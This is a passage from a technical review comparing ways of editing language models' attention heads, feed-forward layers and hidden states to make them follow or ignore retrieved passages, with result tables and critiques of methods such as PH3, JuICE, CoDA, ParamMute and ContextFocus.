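| CAD | 56.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 37.0 |
| PH3, 200 examples | 51.0 | 48.2 | 25.3 | 29.4 | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| PH3, 4 examples | 50.2 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 9.9 |
| JuNE (one pass) | 38.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| JuICE | 58.4 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 13.0 |

JuICE's gains over the unedited models look large for the first three, at 19.7 points for Gemma, 25.0 for Llama 2 and 16.8 for Llama 3. Its gains over the best alternative are much smaller, at 1.5 points over CAD on Gemma, 1.3 over PH3 on Llama 2 and 0.6 over CAD on Llama 3. On Llama 3, it also leads a plain instruction to use the passage by 1.9 points. For a gain of that size, it makes sense to try a better-worded instruction before editing ten or twenty heads and running the model twice.

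On the other three models, which appear only in the paper's appendix, CAD wins by 13.6, 11.0 and 24.0 points. The Olmo figure may be unreliable, because Olmo's scores for CAD and for the prompt are identical on the four other datasets in this test, which could be a copying error. Averaged over all six models, CAD reaches 40.1% on NQ-Swap and JuICE 35.6%.

JuICE nevertheless performs best on average across Li and colleagues' five datasets. The four besides NQ-Swap come from MemoTrap, whose tasks ask for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase, such as "early" after "Better late than". JuICE does very well on these. On proverb endings, it raises Llama 3's score from 24.5% to 75.4%, while CAD reaches 33.1%. But the researchers also used proverb endings to choose the heads, and that task accounts for more than half of JuICE's average lead over CAD on Llama 3. The NQ-Swap results are more relevant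 to someone running a question-answering system.

There was no obvious reason to expect heads chosen on a few proverbs to help with Wikipedia passages, and heads chosen on question answering might do better. The second run also contributes to JuICE's gains. JuICE gained 19.7 points on Gemma and 25.0 on Llama 2, while the one-pass variant, with heads chosen in the same way, gained nothing on Gemma and 5.2 points on Llama 2.

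### A later test on newer models

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on four newer models trained to follow instructions. They kept only questions that each model could answer without a passage. On NQ-Swap, they counted responses that contained the planted answer but not the memorised one. They also tried JuICE on CRAG, a set of factual questions with passages retrieved from the web, some out of date or only partly relevant.

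| Model | NQ-Swap, no edit | NQ-Swap, PH3 | NQ-Swap, JuICE | CRAG, no edit | CRAG, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 27.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 58.3 | 27.3 | 25.8 |

(The paper's table of NQ-Swap results credits each method to the other's inventors, so these columns rely on the methods' names.)

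JuICE still works on planted answers, with an average gain of 10.9 points against 5.7 for PH3. On the web passages, it helps none of the four models and slightly hurts three. The RGB set has 100 questions whose retrieved passages support a false answer, and a model succeeds by following the passages. Even there, JuICE improves only Gemma-2-9B, leaves Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, and lowers the other two by about 4 points. It also lowers all four models' scores for following formatting and length instructions by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

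Lou and colleagues were promoting their own steering vector, so they had less reason to tune JuICE carefully for each task. The drops on CRAG are also small, about 2 points at most. But if the edit made models use retrieved text better in general, at least one of the four should have improved. More likely, JuICE shifts the choice between two clear, competing answers, and most mistakes on real web passages have other causes, such as the model missing the relevant sentence or the passage not containing one.

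### Making models ignore a false passage

JuICE gets its best results on the opposite task, recovering the memorised answer when the passage is false. Li and colleagues tested six subjects: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. They chose the heads using only the capitals data. The table gives average accuracy over the six.

| Method | Gemma: no passage | Gemma: sentence | Gemma: paragraph | Llama 3: no passage | Llama 3: sentence | Llama 3: paragraph |
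|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Prompt | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| PH3, 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| PH3, 4 examples | 63.5 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 41.9 |
| JuNE (one pass) | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

When given a false paragraph, the unedited models answer almost no questions correctly, and telling them to ignore it hardly helps. With JuICE, Gemma does nearly as well with the false paragraph as it did with no passage, and Llama 3 does better than it did without one. This result is far more convincing than the one on NQ-Swap, and it held up when the researchers reworded the prompts. However, the false paragraphs follow a few fixed templates that repeat the false answer several times, so they are more uniform than real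 misinformation.

PH3 compares less well with JuICE here than on NQ-Swap, though not in every case. In Llama 2, it nearly matches JuICE on single sentences (82.0% against 82.5%) but falls behind on paragraphs (54.5% against 83.0%). The claim that PH3's heads don't transfer from capitals to company headquarters also depends on passage length. In Llama 2, they transfer well with a false sentence, where PH3 scores 74.0% and JuICE 74.3%. With a false paragraph, PH3 drops to 12.1% while JuICE stays at 73.6%. This would be expected if some of the heads that PH3 removes switch from supporting the memorized answer to supporting the passage's answer as the passage gets longer.

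Without a passage there is no conflict, so an ideal edit would change nothing. JuICE avoids the damage that PH3 does to Gemma here, and leaves Gemma's average at 79.1%. It raises Llama 3's average from 78.7% to 84.5%, but nearly all of that gain comes from questions about book authors, where the score rose from 55.6% to 86.5%. An edit probably can't add knowledge of who wrote a book, so the unedited model may have already stored many of these answers but failed to produce them in the expected form.

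All these no-conflict results are for heads chosen to favour memory. Li and colleagues did not run the same check on the setting that makes models follow passages, which uses different heads and is the one people building a retrieval system would normally want.

As with PH3, someone has to pick one of the two settings before the questions arrive, and Li and colleagues leave the choice to the user, depending on the application. Choosing one setting for a whole system is hard because a retriever can return an accurate passage for one question and a false one for the next. In the memory setting, Llama 3 answers as though the passage weren't there, so it would presumably also ignore a passage that corrected an outdated fact.

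## Editing attention weights, feed-forward layers and hidden states

PH3 and JuICE change how much a head contributes to the answer, but not which tokens it attends to. Other researchers have edited the attention weights, the values that heads copy, the feed-forward layers, or the hidden state that all these parts share.

### Pointing heads at the relevant document

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied distraction rather than knowledge conflict. Each Natural Questions item came with 20 retrieved documents, one of which contained the answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 59.4% of the test questions correctly when given all 20 documents, 84.7% when given only the relevant one, and 27.6% when given only the other 19.

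The researchers scored each head by the share of its attention on the relevant document while the model wrote its answer. Only 37 of the 672 heads averaged more than a tenth. These heads mostly differ from retrieval heads, as only 5 of the top 20 on this score were also in the top 20 on the copying score. When the model answered correctly, the strongest head gave 29% of its attention to the relevant document and 12.5% to the irrelevant document it attended to most. When the model was wrong on a question it could answer from the relevant document alone, the head gave 10.6% to the relevant document and 20.2% to the top irrelevant one.

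To test whether attention was the cause, Zhu and colleagues first edited it directly. If a head gives the relevant document a share $\pi$ of its attention, the edit changes that share to $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescales the rest. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 20% becomes 85%. Applying the edit to the top 20 heads raised accuracy to 91.6%, higher than with the relevant document alone. Applying the same kind of edit to fewer than 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points. As with the attention edit by Basu and colleagues, someone must mark the right text in advance.

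Focus directions are an attempt to do without the marking. For each chosen head, the researchers learn one vector to add to every query and one to add to every key:

$$W = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Q+\alpha d_Q)(K+\alpha d_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Training adjusts $d_Q$ and $d_K$ to maximise attention to the relevant document, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Accuracy peaked at 67.1%, with 20 heads and $\alpha = 0.3$. This was a gain of 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain from editing the same number of heads when the experimenters marked the relevant document. Accuracy was 67.0% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 65.1% at 0.5, but fell to 45.8% at 1.0, far below the unedited model. Editing more than 20 heads always did worse than editing 20.

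Some algebra helps explain the gap. For a current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the match score becomes

$$q_i\cdot k_j + \alpha\, d_Q\cdot k_j + \alpha\, q_i\cdot d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q\cdot d_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every earlier token, so they cancel in the softmax, leaving $d_Q\cdot k_j$. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys to mark positions. If the vectors are added before the rotation, the last two terms depend on how far away a token is, but not on what it is.) In these prompts the question comes after the documents, and a token's key depends only on the text up to that token, so a document's keys contain nothing about the question. The direct effect of the edit therefore can't depend on whether a document answers the question.

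The training data support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues trained the vectors on prompts that contained only the relevant document, so training could teach them to favour documents over instructions but did not require them to distinguish one document from another. In the test, most of the extra attention came from the first tokens of the input, not from the irrelevant documents. Even so, the strongest head's attention to the relevant document rose from 21% to 40% at a strength of 0.4, while its attention to the leading irrelevant one rose only from 16% to 21%. Perhaps the edited heads in earlier layers bring in more information from every document, and later heads use it to find the relevant one.

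The gain did not carry over reliably to HELMET, a benchmark of long-input tasks. On its retrieval-augmented questions at 32,000 tokens, the same Llama model scored 63.0 without the edit, 62.1 with ten edited heads and 60.3 with twenty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about a point and Ministral-8B barely changed. Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of 48 combinations of model, length and task category improved with either a positive or a negative strength, but they tried four settings for each combination. If the edits only added noise, the best of four would still beat the baseline in about 80% of cases, or 38 of 48.

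### Amplifying what the heads copy

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, start from the idea that copying need not be the job of a few special heads. If the values at the evidence tokens were stronger, more heads would carry the evidence forward. They first use labelled answers to find the layers where hallucinated and factual tokens begin to differ, which are mostly in the middle and later part of the model. In those layers, CoDA does the following while the model runs:

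1. Average the attention weights over all heads, and pick the $K$ context tokens that receive the most attention. These are the anchors.
2. For each head, measure how similar every token's value vector is to the anchors' value vectors, and rescale the result to a number $S_j$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the head's attention to token $j$ by

$$w_j = \alpha + (2-2\alpha)\,\sigma\big(\tau(S_j - 0.5)\big)$$

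where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how steep it is. A token of middling similarity keeps its weight. The others are scaled by a factor between $\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.6$ no token loses or gains more than 40%.

On the six question sets of CoFaithfulQA, CoDA gave the passage's answer 72.0% of the time on average, against 63.4% for the unedited model. Shi and colleagues write that CoDA did best on all six, but their table shows a training method called DDR slightly ahead on Natural Questions (63.3% to 63.1%) and a decoding method called COIECD slightly ahead on TriviaQA (63.6% to 63.1%).

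This table has a more serious problem. Nearly all the scores for other methods, including the unedited model, are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for items where the model's memory contradicts the passage. But the item counts Shi and colleagues give for their own evaluation, such as 3,010 for Natural Questions, are the counts of items where memory and passage agree. Either the counts are a mistake, or the table compares CoDA on easier questions with the other methods on harder ones, in which case it wouldn't show that CoDA helps.

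A separate test compared CoDA with ReDeEP's method for reducing hallucinations. On RAGTruth, a set of retrieval-based answers with labelled hallucinations, GPT-4o judged CoDA's answers more faithful for 56% to 61% of items, depending on the model. Style may explain some of these wins. In three of the five examples that Shi and colleagues discuss, the two answers had the same content, and in one of those three the evaluator preferred CoDA's answer because it put a robot's name in quotation marks.

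To test long, noisy contexts, Shi and colleagues kept the gold evidence in every prompt and added passages from other questions. CoDA's share of passage answers fell less than that of the unedited model or ReDeEP on all six question sets. CoDA increased running time by 25% for a prompt of 100 tokens and by 13% for one of 2,600.

Unrelated passages are the easiest kind of noise, though. CoDA treats the tokens the model already attends to most as evidence, without checking whether they answer the question. The model probably attends most to the right passage anyway when the padding is unrelated, but with real distractors it often doesn't, as Zhu and colleagues found in cases where their model answered wrongly. CoDA would then tend to choose its anchors from the wrong document and amplify similar text.

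### Muting feed-forward layers, then training

ParamMute, by Huang and colleagues, weakens the layers thought to store the memorised answer. The researchers measured the share of feed-forward neurons that were active in each layer as the model produced an answer, then compared answers that contradicted the passage with answers that agreed with it. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, activity was higher for the contradicting answers, mainly in layers 20 to 29.

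Huang and colleagues collected both groups of answers by asking the questions without a passage, so all the answers came from the model's memory. The comparison therefore separates wrong memories from right ones, but it may not separate recalling an answer from copying it from a passage, which the edit is supposed to affect.

ParamMute then mutes the eight feed-forward layers with the largest gap. In the main experiments the damping factor $\lambda$ is 0, so these layers contribute nothing. Muting ten or more layers sharply reduced the share of passage answers.

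The second step fine-tunes the muted model on 32,580 question-and-passage pairs. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the passage and $y$ for the right answer, the loss has two parts:

$$-\log P(y\mid q,c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[\gamma - \log P(y\mid q,c) + \log P(y\mid q)\big]_+$$

The first term rewards the right answer when the passage is present. The second is zero once the passage makes the right answer more likely by a margin $\gamma$, which rises from 1 to 5 during training. At a margin of 5, the right answer is about 148 times more likely with the passage than without it. The model can reach that margin by using the passage better, but also by getting worse at giving the right answer without it.

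Huang and colleagues ran each step without the other. The figures are averages over CoFaithfulQA:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Passage's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Muting without training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training without muting | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

After the fine-tuning, muting raises the share of answers that match the passage by less than 0.1 points and lowers the share of memorised answers by 0.8 points. DDR, which trains the model without muting, also averages 69.5%. ParamMute's gains therefore come mostly from fine-tuning, though its name and abstract give more prominence to muting.

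The second row suggests that muting works well by itself, but another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. There, muting alone made the model's answers less similar to the passage's answer (0.63, down from 0.81 for the unedited model with the passage). It also raised the perplexity of the right answer from 7.4 to 46.9 when the passage was present, meaning the model gave that answer a much lower probability. Training brought the perplexity down to 1.6. Perhaps the "without training" version in the table kept part of the training. If it didn't, the two results are hard to reconcile.

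It is also unclear what muting does on ordinary questions, where the model's memory and the passage agree. Huang and colleagues report in one paragraph that muting made correct answers to these questions more likely, and in the next that it made them slightly less likely.

The full ParamMute method works on larger models. The unedited Qwen2.5-14B followed 7.9% of ConFiQA's counterfactual passages, and ParamMute raised this to 71.7%. On CoFaithfulQA, where the passages are true, the gain was much smaller, from 62.1% to 68.1%.

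Every passage in these tests contained the answer counted as right, so the tests don't show what happens when retrieval misses the answer. In the closest measurement, the model received no passage, and the perplexity of the right answer rose from 28 in the unedited model to infinity after both steps. The model's memory was already wrong on these questions, so there was little correct knowledge to remove. Still, this result is expected from a loss that rewards forgetting, and the measurement would be worth repeating on facts the model knows.

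### Adding a vector to the hidden state

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, built a steering vector from 1,501 NQ-Swap items. They ran each question twice, once with the altered passage and an instruction to answer from it, and once with neither. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the last token:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[h(\text{instruction}, \text{passage}, \text{question}) - h(\text{question})\big]$$

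While the model writes its answer, ContextFocus adds $2v$ to the hidden state of every new token at a single layer, the 13th in Llama-3.1-8B.

The instruction contributes an important part of ContextFocus's effect. On NQ-Swap, the unedited model gave the planted answer 55.5% of the time. A vector built from the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, one built from the instruction alone to 64.0%, and one built from both to 75.4%. ContextFocus is therefore partly a prompt in another form, so it is especially important to compare it with actual prompts.

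Anand and colleagues provide one on ConFiQA. In the prompt, they attribute the passage to someone called Bob and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows how often the models gave the false answer that the passage supports. The questions in ConFiQA's three parts are about a single fact, a chain of facts with one false link, and a chain with several false links.

| Model and question type | No edit | Prompt | Steering | Both |
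|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single fact | 35.3% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one false link | 30.2% | 36.9% | 54.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several | 12.5% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B, single fact | 58.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| Mistral-7B, one false link | 29.3% | 42.0% | 40.5% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B, several | 19.7% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, single fact | 47.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
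| Llama-3.1-70B, one false link | 37.1% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, several | 28.8% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 53.4% |

On single facts, steering beats the prompt by less than two points in all three models. On chains of facts, it does much better than the prompt in the small Llama model but worse in the other two. The case for steering is stronger in the last column, where adding the vector to the prompt improves on the prompt alone in all nine rows, by 2.4 to 18.6 points. This is better evidence than the PH3 or JuICE results that an edit can add something to a good prompt. The smallest gains are in the largest model, on chains of facts.

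Fine-tuning still did better in some cases. ContextDPO trains the model to prefer answers that follow the passage. With the same prompt, it reached 81.1% on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B, but it used 13,500 training examples, nine times as many as the vector used.

The steering strength must be chosen carefully here too. In a separate run on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that came from the passage rose from 36.1% with no steering to 60.3% at a strength of 1 and 70.8% at 2. It then fell to 57.3% at 3 and 24.3% at 4. At a strength of 4, more than half of the responses contained noticeable repetition.

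In one printed example, the passage wrongly credits John Williams with the score of *Titanic*. The unedited model replied that James Horner wrote it, "not John Williams, as mentioned in the context". With steering, it credited Williams without correcting the passage. Anand and colleagues note that the unedited model often flagged the false claims. Steering also cut the average response from 31 tokens to 16. Many of the "unfaithful" answers that steering eliminated were probably corrections of this kind.

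All the passages in these tests were false, so the experiments don't show whether the vector helps a model accept a true correction or how it affects the model's response to distractors. Other researchers have since used distractors in stress tests of steering vectors.

### One number that sets the source

ContextFocus only steers the model towards the passage. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) looked for a control that could steer a model either towards the passage or away from it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that made a false claim, asked about it, and told the model either to use only the context or to ignore it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in that last instruction.

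They then swapped attention outputs between the two runs to find where the instruction takes effect. Swapping them at layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the model's choice of source, but the chosen answer appeared only around layer 24. The model apparently selects a source first and looks up the answer later.

If the choice is a separate piece of information, it might lie along a single direction in the hidden state. The researchers trained a unit vector $u$ at layer 16 so that swapping only the component along $u$ would swap the answer. At that point they could drop the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

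$$\tilde h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Setting the component to $c = 6$ should make the model follow the passage, and setting it to $c = -6$ should make it rely on its memory. This replaces the component's old value, whereas adding a steering vector shifts it. For example, if the component is 5 in one prompt and −2 in another, adding 4 gives 9 and 2, while setting it to 6 gives 6 in both.

Minder and colleagues measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the passage's answer at one setting and the memorised answer at the other. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the direction and 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruct model, which had not been trained on the task. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions,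 the direction scored 0% without examples in the prompt but worked very well with ten. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

This is probably the neatest result among the edits, since changing one number at one layer does what PH3 does with two sets of dozens of heads. An operator could in principle set the number differently for every question, but would need some other way to decide which setting is right. The passages were again deliberately false. The control worked best when the model could copy the answer directly, and less well when the passage changed one step of a calculation and the model had to work out the rest.

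### Is copying easier to switch on than off?

If an edit makes a model copy too readily, it matters how hard that is to reverse. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested both directions with one vector, on three small models with one or two billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. One sentence asserts it ("the capital of France is Rome"), and the other mentions Rome in connection with, say, the weather. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states at the false answer's tokens:

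$$v = \bar h_{\text{irrelevant}} - \bar h_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes "Rome" look like a passing mention, so the model should fall back on "Paris", while a negative $\alpha$ makes a passing mention look like an answer.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying from the passage is easier to induce than recall. An edit of strength −3 induced copying with little effect on fluency, whether they applied it to the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token. Restoring the memorised answer took a strength of +30, made the text less fluent, and worked only at the false answer's tokens. They argue that the model has already accepted the passage by the last token.

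"Easier" doesn't mean that it worked more often, though. With the question placed first, the table shows the best results on PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects:

| Model | Memorised answer restored | Copying induced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

When the passage came first, the rates for copying fell to 3%, 21% and 8%, while those for recall were 54%, 70% and 52%. The strengths of 3 and 30 also aren't directly comparable, because they multiply different vectors. The researchers computed a separate vector for each layer, and the best layers for recall were earlier than those for copying.

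Edits meant to increase faithfulness could also make a model treat an irrelevant name as an answer. The test sentences used to induce copying were of the type "Official logs include the Rome entry", which doesn't say what the capital of France is, so a model that answers "Rome" is neither correct nor faithful. A small intervention was enough to make the models do this at least some of the time.

The asymmetry matters little for undoing an edit that the operator can switch off, but it matters more for permanent changes, such as ParamMute's training. If the asymmetry holds, an operator can't expect to cancel a learned tendency to copy by adding an equal and opposite vector. They would need a much stronger vector on the tokens of the false answer, which means knowing which tokens are false. It is safer to keep the original weights so that they can be restored.

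The asymmetry may not be general. Minder and colleagues switched an 8-billion-parameter model both ways between memorised answers and passages from the last token, with settings of equal size, and JuICE was much more convincing at restoring memorised answers than at making models follow passages. The last token may be "too late" only for a vector made by averaging and subtracting, since a direction trained to control the choice seems to do better.

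### Are heads the best place to edit?

Comparing gains across papers is unreliable. On NQ-Swap, ContextFocus raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19.9 points, while JuICE raised the score of a model with the same name by 5.1 points in a test by Lou and colleagues. But the unedited models scored 55.5% and 49.4% respectively, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. Neither Anand and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues ran PH3 or JuICE on their own questions.

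Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They muted different parts of the same eight layers of Llama-3-8B, gave every version the same training, and tested them all on CoFaithfulQA:

| Part muted | Passage's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training only) | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention layers | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Both | 62.5% | 6.0% |

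Muting feed-forward layers works slightly better than muting attention. However, Huang and colleagues chose the eight layers by their feed-forward activity, which favours the feed-forward option, and they muted every attention head in a layer rather than selected ones. Muting attention this crudely lowers the score by only about a point after training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well muting carefully chosen heads could work.

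By contrast, the CoFaithfulQA table from Shi and colleagues favors editing attention. CoDA, which edits what attention heads copy, averages 72.0%, against 69.5% for ParamMute and 68.1% for ReDeEP, and it needs no fine-tuning. This would be good evidence for editing attention if all three methods answered the same questions, but the item counts make it unclear whether they did.

There is no good evidence that either attention heads or feed-forward layers are the best place to edit. In what may be the clearest comparison on shared data, Zhu and colleagues edited the same 20 heads of one model on one set of questions, and gained 32 points when they marked the relevant document and 8 when they didn't. Knowing which passage to use made a much larger difference than any choice of component in these experiments, which supports edits that use outside information, such as a score for each passage's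 credibility.

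## What the edits do when passages are wrong or irrelevant

When a passage is false and the model's memory is correct, every answer that an edit switches from memory to the passage changes from right to wrong. A ten-point gain in faithfulness can therefore lower correctness by up to ten points. The drop is smaller only if some of the new faithful answers replace answers that were already wrong, such as "Lyon" in the France example.

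Retrieval can also return distractors, which are passages that are true but irrelevant. If the question asks for the capital of France and a passage discusses only the population of Lyon, a model that copies too readily may answer "Lyon". When a prompt mixes true and false passages, they may support different answers, so the model can't follow them all. There is less evidence on these mixtures than on the other cases.

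### False passages, scored against the truth

Most studies of head edits report only how often the model gives the planted answer. Hagström and colleagues also report how often it gives the true one, though only in an appendix. Their benchmark, CUB, compares seven methods on 11 models and three datasets, using true, false and irrelevant passages. Two of the methods are versions of PH3, one set to favour the passage (the context setting) and the other to favour the model's memory (the memory setting). They ran PH3 on six of the models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters.

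The simplest dataset, CounterFact, uses single sentences about facts that the models mostly know, and 80% of its items are about capitals. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the sentence was false.

| Model | False answer, no edit | False answer, context setting | True answer, no edit | True answer, context setting | True answer, memory setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 | 99.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
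| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5 | 89.7 | 37.2 | 2.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 | 99.0 | 41.9 | 0.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.7 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 35.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 96.3 | 52.2 | 0.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.9 | 84.0 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 50.9 |

On average, the context setting raised the share of false answers by 35 percentage points and lowered the share of true ones by 30. So about 85% of the gain in faithfulness came from replacing true answers with false ones, and the rest came from replacing answers that matched neither source. The setting could barely improve accuracy on true sentences, because the unedited models already answered 99% of those questions correctly.

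A prompt can make answers less accurate in the same way, because the loss comes from following false text, whatever method makes the model follow it. Hagström and colleagues also picked the best of about a dozen prompts for each model. With its chosen prompt, GPT-4.1 followed 95.6% of the false sentences, up from 25.7%, and its true answers fell from 72.7% to 4.4%.

On Natural Questions, where the passages are real Wikipedia text with a planted wrong answer, PH3 hardly changed anything. The six models gave the true answer 13.0% of the time on average when unedited, 13.3% with the context setting and 13.0% with the memory setting. The scoring is lenient, counting a response as true if its first token matches any token of the right answer. The context setting also failed to make the models follow these passages more often, so this result doesn't show that the setting is safe. An edit that did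 raise faithfulness here would presumably lower the share of true answers.

Few other studies allow this comparison. Zhang and colleagues, who steer sparse autoencoder features, tested their method on FaithEval's counterfactual passages. These come with no true passage or true answer, so the test can measure only the benefit of following the text.

### Edits that resist false statements

Some researchers have edited heads to make models rely less on the context, and judged the results by whether the answers were true. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the true continuation is "Apple". They found a few heads that favour the true answer by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, rather than by raising the score of "Apple".

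Strengthening that attention should therefore make the model less likely to repeat the falsehood. Ortu and colleagues increased two attention weights in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-6.9B fivefold. Among answers that were either the true or the false one, the share that were true rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to 50% in Pythia. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that reads images. When a picture contradicted common knowledge, raising the attention of some heads and lowering that of others brought factual accuracy to 74%.

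In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the heads suppress copying of true statements as well as false ones. Strengthening them therefore apparently reduces copying in general, rather than protecting specifically against false passages. When the researchers reran the experiment with true statements in the prompt, so that the model only had to repeat "Apple", accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the heads. At a multiplier of ten, both models gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia's mistakes were mostly words like "the" and "also".

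Campregher and colleagues also noticed that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the true answer in the subject's name, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". At a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. Much of what looked like recovered knowledge may have been copying from another part of the prompt.

An edit that weakens copying protects the model against false passages but also makes it worse at using true ones. PH3's context setting helps the model use true passages but also makes it more likely to follow false ones. Both trade-offs arise because neither edit depends on whether the passage is true.

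Whether following a false text is a mistake also depends on the task. A summary that accurately reports a false claim is still good if it attributes the claim to the document, but someone who asks a factual question usually wants the true answer. In a summarising test, Zahraei and colleagues steered a model to report claims that it would normally reject, and faithfulness rose from 76% to 93% on 100 items. The benefit collapsed at about twice the best steering strength.

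### Distractors on Natural Questions

The next table compares methods on Natural Questions by BCU, which rewards a model for keeping its no-passage answer when the passage is irrelevant. It shows the average change in BCU across the six models on which Hagström and colleagues ran PH3, calculated from the scores in their appendix.

| Method | True passage | Planted false passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
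| No edit (score) | 59.6 | 52.7 | 22.8 |
| PH3, context setting | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| PH3, memory setting | −9.4 | −9.3 | +0.1 |
| Chosen prompt | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | +0.8 | +7.0 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | −3.4 | −4.3 | +16.9 |

Hagström and colleagues write that PH3's context setting consistently improves results on conflicting passages and does much worse on irrelevant ones. That describes the CounterFact results well, but not those on Natural Questions, where the context setting lowered the score on planted passages in five of the six models. The exception was Pythia-6.9B, whose score rose from 43.9% to 46.3%. Most of the changes are small enough to be chance, since each score is based on about 1,650 questions and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The context setting probably had almost no effect on realistic passages.

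PH3's tuning procedure explains part of this. For each dataset, it selected the heads to prune by the average score over true, false and irrelevant passages, using 198 validation items. An edit that strongly favours the passage gains on one type and loses on another, so this procedure tends to select weak edits. On Natural Questions, it selected only one or two heads in three of the models.

The context setting is supposed to prune memory heads, and on CounterFact the tuned version did so in five of the six models. On Natural Questions, tuning chose context heads instead for three of the four Qwen models, because pruning those gave the best results on the validation items. The memory and context labels came from short factual sentences and seem to mean little for long Wikipedia passages.

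On CounterFact, where the edit did have a strong effect, average accuracy with an unrelated sentence in the prompt fell from 78.8% to 43.6% under the context setting. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.6% to 6.0%. In one example, the question was where the White Stripes originated, and the unrelated sentence said that a comic was created in Denmark. The model answered "Detroit" without any passage and "Michigan" with the sentence. With both the sentence and the edit, its first token was "C", with a probability of 94%.

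Scores for distractors on Natural Questions were low, with one unedited model keeping its original answer only 23% of the time, but some of the changed answers were improvements. For 14% of the supposedly irrelevant passages, at least five of nine models switched to the right answer after reading them, so some of these passages probably contained the answer. The context setting barely changed average accuracy on distractors, which fell from 32.6% to 32.2%.

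### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same questions

The chosen prompts improved all three columns of the table, but nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose default prompt evidently suited it badly. Without that model, prompting changed the averages by about a point or less. A well-chosen prompt did no comparable harm, and it takes much less work to find than a set of heads.

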